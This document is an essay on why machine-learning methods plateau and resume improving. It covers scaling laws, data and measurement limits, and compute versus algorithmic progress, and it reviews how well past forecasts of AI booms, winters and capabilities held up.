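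MASAI is still far better evidence than there ever was for the old software, and the saving in radiologists' time is beyond serious doubt. Computer-aided mammography went from no measurable benefit in ordinary American clinics to a clear one in a large randomised trial, and the newer method was more fully learned than the old one. The network also had the new task of deciding how many radiologists should read each scan. Because the trial used one AI program in one country, it can't show how much of the gain came from the better network and how much from the new way of using it.

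## Why do learned methods stall, and why do they start improving again?

Learned methods can stall for different reasons. Progress in speech recognition slowed because the models rested on a false assumption. Scores for single proteins probably stopped rising because the predictions were already as accurate as the experiments. More often, learned methods probably stall because each further gain requires more data than the last, and data accumulate slowly in most sciences.

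### How error falls as data grow

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how much data each gain costs. They took neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, trained each one on a small slice of its data, and then repeatedly doubled the slice. With very few examples the networks could do little better than guess. After that, their error roughly followed a simple law:

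error = E∞ + a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of training examples, and E∞ is the error that would remain however many examples the network had. The second term is the reducible error. The number a sets its size, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.

Suppose E∞ is 5, b is 0.3, and the reducible error is 20 with 1,000 examples. Ten times as much data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5.

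| Training examples | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The first 9,000 extra examples reduce error by 10 points, and the last 900,000 reduce it by 2.5. On average, each of the later examples reduces error by 1/400 as much as each of the earlier ones.

A field that doubles its data every year moves down one row of this table about every three years, so its progress looks steady. A field that starts with 1,000 examples and adds 10% a year needs 24 years to reach the second row. In the first year its error falls from 25 to about 24.4, a change that differences between one year's test and the next could easily hide. People in that field will see a plateau, although the method has not failed. RNA structure prediction, which gains about a hundred new structures a year, is in roughly this position.

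Real exponents are often lower than 0.3. Hestness and colleagues found values of b between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the reducible error takes about 7 times as much data at 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better network designs lowered the whole error curve in their tests but did not make it steeper.

In physics and chemistry, a network's design can also change how steeply it improves with more data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared networks that predict the forces between atoms and found that those with the symmetries of space built in gained more from each increase in data. Expert knowledge can therefore keep its value as data grow, contrary to what Sutton's "bitter lesson" would suggest.

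The error can also start falling faster as the data grows. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, calculated how about 200,000 metals respond to light and trained networks on between 2,500 and 160,000 of them. At first b was only 0.15–0.18, so doubling the data cut the error by about 11%. Somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 examples, b rose to around 0.4, and doubling the data then cut the error by about 24%. The largest earlier collections of such spectra held fewer than 30,000, so anyone relying on them would have seen almost only the slow improvement and might have given up. This is one task, and medium-sized networks showed no such change, but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that slow improvement will stay slow with much more data.

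### Measurement limits and changed conditions

More data cannot remove E∞. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) derives this for a simple case of recovering an image from noisy measurements. The noise sets a floor on the error, and once the error is close to that floor, more training examples make no difference. Better instruments would lower the floor, so progress in such a field depends on the people who build them.

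Consistent mistakes in the training data are harder to notice than random noise. About four-fifths of the structures in the Protein Data Bank come from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers build a model of the protein, calculate how it would scatter X-rays, and adjust it until the result resembles what they measured. Wych reports in *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem* that the remaining mismatch averages about 25%, compared with 5–10% for small molecules. This suggests that the models leave something out, such as the protein's movements and the water around it, though it doesn't mean that a quarter of the atoms are in the wrong place. A network trained on these models will leave out the same things, and more structures of the same kind won't help. Wych therefore doubts that drug companies will gain much by pooling their private structures.

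Crystallographers also usually freeze their crystals to about −173°C, while a drug has to work at 37°C. A network can predict frozen structures almost perfectly and still mislead someone designing a drug, because proteins change shape and move differently when they are warm. The test score then keeps rising without the method becoming more useful. Fixing this requires data from the conditions in which people will use the method, which are often the hardest data to collect.

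### Checking, and the loss of interest

If a computer can check answers quickly, a learned method can make its own training data. A program that checks one attempt a minute can check about 10,000 in the week a laboratory might need to test one. This difference is a large part of why mathematics, where Lean can check proofs, advanced so much faster than materials science.

In some natural sciences, the equations provide a checker of this kind. In one branch of quantum chemistry, a network represents the behaviour of a molecule's electrons, and an algorithm adjusts the network to minimise the energy calculated from the laws of quantum mechanics. This method needs no measured examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which the error of such networks kept falling as the networks grew, even on molecules that are difficult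 for other methods. However, each molecule needs a long calculation, which takes a lot of computing power.

Progress can also stall because people lose interest. Spending on hardware for the leading chess programs peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell. The programs still improved, because hardware got cheaper and volunteers kept working on the software. Scientific problems have fewer volunteers, so once funders and journals regard a problem as solved, the remaining errors may persist for years.

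### How a series of stalled methods keeps improving

A single learned method tends to improve along an S-shaped curve and then flatten out, but a class of methods can improve for much longer if researchers keep developing new ones. Suppose each new method cuts the error by 40% and then levels off. Three in succession would take the error from 50 to 30, then 18, then about 11, a total fall of 78% despite the three plateaus.

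In such a history a plateau is weak evidence about the class. Suppose that each new method brings two years of gains followed by three flat ones. The class is then flat in 60% of years even though it is still improving, while a class that has finished improving is flat in all of them. Someone who thinks the two equally likely and then observes a flat year should raise the probability that the class is finished from 50% to only

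1 / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 63%

A long run of flat years is stronger evidence of a permanent stall than a short one, but pauses vary widely in length. Seventeen years passed between the critique of the perceptron and the paper that popularised a way to train networks with more layers.

Nothing guarantees that researchers will find the next method. The class "learned methods" is also easy to defend because it is so broad that almost any future success will belong to it. The argument therefore shows only that a stalled method is a poor reason to dismiss other learned methods.

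Language models offer a recent example. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published for its own models and OpenAI's. From June 2024 to February 2025, the pretraining loss of three successive Claude Sonnet models stayed at 0.279, while their score on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests rose from 130 to 140.5. At OpenAI, the reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Improvement had moved to reinforcement learning. Then pretraining started improving again too, and Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased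 model in November.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared. These are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist later pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. This would make sense if one new technique had reached the two companies at different times. But the evaluation organisation METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI doing a growing share of the research.

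### What keeps hand-built methods improving?

Hand-built methods improve when they get more computing power, better observations or more expert labour. Weather models have had plenty of all three. ECMWF's grid spacing shrank from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Halving the spacing takes about eight times as much computation, so the finer grid alone multiplied the computation needed by roughly 13,000. XCON depended mostly on expert labour, which does not get cheaper every year as computing does.

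Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much computing contributed in five fields. For each field, they recorded performance and computing power for past systems or years, fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

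| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 | Error 0.30–0.36°F lower | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points of GDT_TS | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

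The figures for weather, oil and most of chess concern hand-built methods, while the best Go and protein systems were learned. In all five fields, equal gains required multiplying the computing power. The American weather service's computing power grew by about 48% a year, or tenfold every six years, and each tenfold increase cut the error in three-day forecasts by about a third of a degree. Hand-built weather models therefore face diminishing returns much as learned methods do. Their progress looks steady because the supply of computing grew exponentially for sixty years. If that growth slowed, as Thompson and colleagues fear it will, the weather models' progress would level off too.

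The percentages are less certain than they look. Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if neither causes the other. Thompson and colleagues reply that people in these fields have tested the link directly. The weather service, for example, lets a forecast run past its scheduled time to test whether a faster computer would improve it. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not confirm the exact percentages. The protein figure is based on only five systems, because almost none of about 200 papers reported the amount of computing used. For oil, the team had planned to study four companies but had usable data for only one.

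More importantly, the shares include gains from the new algorithms needed to use faster computers. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. The test of old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines better separates the effects of algorithms and hardware, and it found that new algorithms helped more.

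### Computing power or better algorithms?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

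The two findings concern different things. Thompson and colleagues asked how closely performance followed computing power over decades, and they credited computing with the gains from algorithms that came along with it. Kaplan was writing about a few years of language models and the computation in a single training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that algorithmic progress in that setting usually means developers need less computation to reach the same capability. But a company can spend heavily on experiments to learn how to train its final model cheaply, so Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

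Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

On these assumptions, doubling the computing available for experiments speeds up progress by 37%, even with the same number of researchers. The exponents are guesses, but the model shows how more computing for experiments can lead to what later looks like progress from better algorithms.

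Some algorithms also need a lot of computing power before their advantage becomes clear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small models Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could reconstruct at large scale came from the transformer and from a better balance between network size and the amount of data. They tested only tiny networks, so the large-scale figures are extrapolations. If those figures are right, it makes little sense to divide the credit between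 computing and algorithms, because each made the other more valuable.

Estimates of the pace differ widely for similar reasons. The usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 is that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for 2023 to 2025. It counts both stages of training and tracks the model that reaches each level with the least computation, which is often a later one that benefits from others' work.

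### Can general-purpose models make up for missing data?

A model trained on many fields may need less data in a new one. In the error law, its earlier training would act like extra examples. If that training were equivalent to 9,000 examples in the field from the table, the error with 1,000 real examples would be 15 instead of 25. With a million real examples, it would make almost no difference, and it could never reduce E∞. Earlier training should therefore help most where data are scarcest, provided that it is relevant to the new field.

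Protein language models directly test this idea. They train only on protein sequences, which are plentiful, in the hope that they will learn to predict the effects of mutations, for which measurements are scarce. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested fourteen models of the same design, each trained on the sequences known in a different year from 2011 to 2024, against experiments on more than 200 sets of mutations. More sequences did not reliably improve the predictions. Performance fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database had gained a billion sequences, and even in the best year the average correlation between predictions and measurements was only 0.38. New sequences increasingly resembled old ones, so the amount of information grew more slowly than the number of sequences.

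When Spinner and colleagues also gave the models a tenth of the measurements for each protein, the correlation rose to 0.52. That figure is somewhat inflated, because mutations at the same position could appear in both training and testing. For one thoroughly studied bacterial enzyme, however, the correlation for models given no measurements rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 as sequences accumulated. Extra sequences seem to help where they cover a protein's relatives well.

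A network can train on many molecules without learning the physics they share. *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) tested networks on the energy of two hydrogen atoms as they move apart, about the simplest problem in chemistry. Networks trained only on stable molecules got it badly wrong, regardless of their size or the amount of data. They needed stretched and compressed molecules in their training data.

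The results from 2026 are mixed. OpenAI used one model across most areas of mathematics, and SynthEx used general language models to plan difficult syntheses, where planners trained only on reaction records had struggled. But general-purpose agents did little better than chance at protein folding without databases to consult, and the leading teams in the year's virtual-cell contest all drew on real experiments.

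These cases seem to differ in whether the missing knowledge has already been written down. Mathematicians and chemists have published a great deal about why their methods work, and a language model can apply that knowledge to a problem with few examples. But nobody has written down how an unstudied cell type responds when a gene is switched off. Someone has to do the experiments to find out, though a general-purpose model may suggest which ones would be most informative.

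## How well have people forecast AI's plateaus and breakthroughs?

Whether people should discount forecasts of lasting progress from machine learning depends on how past forecasts turned out. The best-known forecasts are a biased sample because people mostly remember those that were very wrong or strikingly right.

### Simon and the early optimists

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Haigh quotes the passage in Communications of the ACM and notes that Simon also expected computers to match the brain's ability to solve problems within the next decade. Twenty-five years later, in 1985, the most celebrated AI program in industry configured orders for computers. Slow adoption by employers can't explain why the forecast failed, because Simon had predicted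 what machines would be able to do, not what companies would buy.

Herbert Simon's narrower forecasts eventually came true, but nearly thirty years late. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. McCune's program solved the Robbins problem in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Both programs were hand-built, so the most famous over-optimism in AI's history was about the kind of method that is now supposed to improve steadily.

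Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists more failed forecasts. In 1961 Claude Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. The paper also lists a 2008 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Legg's forecast looked as extravagant as the others in 2021 but has held up far better, though it can't be scored exactly because there is no agreed test for "human level".

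### Hinton on radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed for "10 at most", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and both deadlines have now passed.

Demand for radiologists grew instead. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. Government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,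 adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. That shortage is better evidence about the demand for scans than about who reads them.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Predicting that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise. But his advice to stop training people also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans doctors order, which were outside his field.

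Hinton's advice was plainly bad, but his prediction is harder to judge. In the MASAI trial, AI made a second reader unnecessary for most mammograms, yet a radiologist still read every one. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person would not. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since conceded that he was too quick and thought too narrowly about image analysis. He still says the direction was right, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate. That defence is reasonable, but it supports a different forecast from the one he made.

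### The winter that did not come

Two years after Hinton's remark, some observers expected the boom to collapse. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, argued that image-recognition networks had stopped gaining much once they used about 100 times as much computation as AlexNet, and that DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since its Go program. He also argued that self-driving cars were doing badly, since Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a person taking over and an Uber car had killed a pedestrian. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, and found that Ng was posting about a third as often as in 2016.

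Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars were further off than their makers said. He misread image recognition, where the best networks already had error rates below 4% on the standard test and had little room to improve. About six months after his post, DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the hardest category in CASP. The investment boom he expected to end was still under way in 2026.

Piekniewski gave no date, though he thought the winter might come "sooner rather than later". He compared it to a stock-market crash, which nobody can time but which is almost certain to happen at some point. If the chance of a crash is only 5% each year, the chance of at least one is 64% over 20 years and 92% over 50. A prediction that a winter will come some day is therefore almost certain to come true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do this year. Five months later, in *AI winter*, Piekniewski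 (2018) suggested that the earlier post's popularity, with nearly a quarter of a million views, was almost proof in itself that something was going on, though it was better evidence of how many people were worried.

Mind Matters' *AI Winter Is Coming* (2018) based its forecast mainly on history, noting that a promising wave of AI had crashed roughly every decade since the late 1960s. Brendan Dixon, who wrote it, had built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s and had experienced one of those crashes himself. By January 2020, his answer had become "Yes, and no" in Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?*, and he expected deep learning to last in a way that expert systems had not.

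Dixon was responding to the BBC's *Researchers*, in which several specialists described the mood of the field that month. Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI, spoke of "a general feeling of plateau". The roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred "AI autumn" to "winter". Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind disagreed and expected the next decade to bring more general systems, built partly on methods that had already worked. AlphaFold 2 appeared ten months later, and general-purpose language models followed. Most of the independent academics were wrong, and Kavukcuoglu was right despite his commercial interest in optimism.

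*Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, October 2022) warned that another AI winter could follow if flagship projects such as self-driving vehicles failed. The warning was conditional and hard to fault, but ChatGPT came out eight weeks later, and after that the boom no longer depended much on self-driving vehicles.

### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later wrote a paper with Doug Lenat, is the best-known modern sceptic. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay in Nautilus, is more careful than its title, which people often quote as though he had predicted that progress would stop. He wrote that deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits", and that the scaling laws Jared Kaplan and others had found in 2020 were observations that might not hold forever. Those laws describe how well a model predicts words, which Marcus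 did not consider the same as understanding. He argued that larger models were becoming more fluent but not more trustworthy, and he proposed a hybrid of neural networks and explicit symbols. As evidence he cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a program made only of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one.

The essay also listed blunders by the language model GPT-3, such as its claim that mixing grape juice into cranberry juice would kill the drinker. The blog Astral Codex Ten replied that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later models. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but he thought the underlying problem remained. Examples alone can't easily settle this disagreement, because Marcus's objection concerns the cause of the errors rather than their number.

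Marcus defended the essay in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, telling Hoffmann that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. He also said he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay, although Dreyfus had applied those words to AI in 1965. In early 2025 Marcus conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work, but he considered the essay "bang on" in most other respects.

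Marcus's strongest defence concerns hybrids. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a 3,167-line component with 486 hand-written if-then branches. He calls this a "massive vindication". But nearly any product built on a language model contains ordinary code, so the presence of branches can't show that they are essential. Testing that would require running the same code with an older model, and the same model with simpler code, then comparing how much performance drops in each case.

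Marcus deserves more credit for his 2024 prediction that AI would help most in fields where a computer can verify the answers. Results in mathematics in 2026 bore this out. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else. He stresses how much the proof owed to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Mathlib. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) had left open whether OpenAI's results were a step toward AGI or only a clever use of Lean. The olympiad models of 2025 wrote correct proofs in English without a formal checker, which counts somewhat against the narrower reading.

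If "hitting a wall" means that models would stop improving, the essay's title was wrong within a year or so. If it means that predicting words at ever larger scale would not be enough by itself, the later move to reinforcement learning fits the claim fairly well. Marcus still holds the second position, most recently in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026). His newer warnings are mainly financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that training costs too much and competition is too strong to produce the profits investors expect, which could be true even if the models keep improving.

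### The ceiling of late 2024

A second round of plateau reports came from inside the industry. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Around the same time Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a debate over whether the scaling laws had hit a wall. Fortune (2025) presents both remarks as early signs that Marcus had been right, but Nadella made no forecast. He said only that some scepticism is healthy because scaling laws are observations rather than physical laws.

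The reports had a factual basis, since Anthropic's pretraining loss was flat at the time. But its models kept improving through reinforcement learning, so people who had followed only pretraining wrongly concluded that AI progress had paused.

### A worst case that came true

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale gave one of the most accurate warnings in AI's history, though he thought it unlikely to come true. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of the conference panel he introduced, which included John McDermott, who wrote XCON. Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. In this scenario Japan had given up its Fifth Generation project, every startup had failed, large companies had lost interest, and researchers were hurriedly renaming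 their projects. He then said he did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the 1980s the predicted disaster was happening just as described. That slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy. DARPA did abandon its vehicle at the end of 1987, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. But Japan's project ran until 1992, and some of the startups struggled on into the 2000s.

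The other panellists knew most of the relevant facts but still drew hopeful conclusions. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold steady or increase. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than walk away. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

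Roger Schank's forecast came closest to what happened. He said large firms were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had barely studied the subject, and predicted that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Pentagon. He also admitted that ten years earlier he had promised results within ten years and had not delivered them. John McDermott's answer to a question from the audience was a better guide to the next five years than anyone's stated forecast. Asked for examples of working expert systems other than XCON, he could name several but didn't know how much money they saved or how often people used them.

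### Forecasts about weather and proteins

Forecasts about a single science are easier to score because the predicted event is better defined. In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) thought it "not inconceivable" that physics-based models would one day become obsolete, but said this would first require several fundamental breakthroughs. Within about two years, the deep-learning models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on most average scores, using types of network that already existed.

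This prediction was too pessimistic about forecasting from a given starting state. But Schultz and colleagues had asked whether deep learning could replace the whole system, including the data assimilation. Their answer to that question has not yet been proved wrong, because at the end of 2026 most learned models still start from a physics-based analysis.

There are few dated forecasts about protein structure prediction, so most of the evidence comes from recollections. After AlphaFold 2's success in 2020, the structural biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think that nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. John Moult, a founder of CASP, said he had wondered whether the field would ever get there. Both had seen scores rise sharply in 2018. But after a surprise, people tend to remember their earlier doubts as stronger than they were, so these remarks are weaker evidence than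 a written forecast from 2019.

### Systematic studies of forecast accuracy

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to go beyond famous examples by analysing a collection of 257 published statements about AI's future. They found 95 that implied a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. The dates varied widely, but the most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to sound important but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also explain why experts should do badly at this. Experts are usually most accurate when they get quick feedback on many similar judgements, which nobody can get for an event that has never happened.

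The study's best-known result, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts', came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and that the column used instead recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The spread of the dates and the cluster at 15 to 25 years don't depend on that column.

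Surveys collect many people's answers to the same question at the same time, so the evidence isn't limited to forecasters who chose to publish. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their median forecasts had AI writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition only around 2050. Language models were writing passable school essays by about 2023. By 2026 AI was settling famous conjectures, so the mathematics forecast was too pessimistic by more than two decades.

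In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities and win money or recognition for being right. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. A year later, he compared the forecasts with the actual scores in *AI Forecasting* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
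| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% on MATH by 2025, four years ahead, but models reached that level three years early. They slightly overestimated progress on altered images, which was slow, so they were not pessimistic about learned methods in general.

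A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, scored their short-term forecasts. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Because AI did win gold, those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50% would earn 0.25. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups were, however, too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen.

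The superforecasters may have done badly partly because they rely heavily on base rates, such as how fast similar things have changed before. This usually works well but fails when a trend speeds up. But the benchmarks are related, since one better language model raises the scores on several at once, so the four bad forecasts may reflect little more than one surprise.

### How little the cycles prove

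People who expect another bust often argue from the earlier ones, as Dixon did in 2018. How strong is that argument? Suppose that every boom has the same unknown chance of ending in a bust, and that before looking at history one considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After b busts in n booms, the chance that the next boom ends in a bust is

(b + 1) / (n + 2)

The usual count is two busts in three booms, if the present boom counts as one that has not collapsed. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance that a boom ends in a bust at 60%. But with so few booms, the underlying rate is very uncertain, with a 90% probability of being between about 25% and 90%.

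The answer also depends on which booms one counts. One could leave out the present boom because it isn't over. Haigh recognises only one general winter, and on his account one could treat AI's early growth as a boom that never collapsed, or not as a separate boom.

| Way of counting | Booms | Busts | Chance of a bust next time | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two winters, present boom included | 3 | 2 | 60% | 25–90% |
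| Two winters, present boom left out | 2 | 2 | 75% | 37–98% |
| One winter, early growth counted as a boom | 3 | 1 | 40% | 10–75% |
| One winter, early growth not counted | 2 | 1 | 50% | 14–86% |

All four intervals include both 40% and 75%, so the history is compatible with all four estimates. Even 20 busts in 30 booms would leave an interval of roughly 50–80%, and it will be a very long time before AI has had 30 booms. The calculation also assumes that the booms are alike, although the one that ended worst was in expert systems and the current one is in machine learning. A bust is also a fall in money and interest, which need not stop technical progress.

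### Signs that were visible in advance

Forecasters can do better by looking at the particular field. Five features seem to separate lasting progress from stalls and false starts: plentiful data, answers that are easy to check, blind tests, strong baselines, and scores still well below the highest achievable. Forecasters could have seen all five beforehand, at least roughly.

| Field and year | Plentiful data | Cheap checking | Blind test | Strong baseline | Far from ceiling | What followed |
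|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several slow years |
| Protein structure, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breakthrough in 2020 |
| Single proteins, 2021 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Little further gain |
| Weather, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learned models ahead on most average scores |
| RNA structure, 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow progress |
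| Solvers for fluids, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Claimed speed-ups shrank |
| Effects of genes on cells, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Claimed gains shrank |
| Mathematics, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Famous conjectures settled in 2026 |

Blind tests and strong baselines mostly indicate whether a reported success is real. Data, checking and distance from the ceiling indicate whether a real success is likely to continue. Even all five together don't guarantee progress, because a field can be ready for it while its current method is too limited. Speech recognition had all five in 2004 but still slowed down because hidden Markov models rested on a false assumption.

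There is a more serious problem. People picked these features after seeing how the cases turned out, and anyone filling in such a table already knows the last column. Suppose that someone sorts eight cases into successes and disappointments, then looks through 50 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the outcome. Each one has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight cases by luck, and 9 in 256 of matching at least seven. The chance that at least one of the 50 matches seven or more is

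1 − (1 − 9/256)^50 ≈ 83%

These five features are better supported than that, because there are good reasons why data and checking should matter. Still, the fair test is to apply them to open cases and write down the forecast before the result is known. For example, if they are a good guide, predictions for RNAs without known relatives will improve only slowly until 2028, when CASP is expected to hold its next round, unless someone finds a much richer source of data. A large jump in that round without new data would count against them.

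### The forecasts of November 2026

In late 2026 several forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI much closer. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one of the leading companies.

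Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics.

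Mathematics had every feature in the table, but many fields do not, so that inference needs some care. AI research falls in between, because a program can score a new model automatically, but training the model takes time and a great deal of computing power. The evidence from mathematics therefore supports Patel's shorter date, for AI researchers, better than his date for every field, which includes sciences that require slow experiments.

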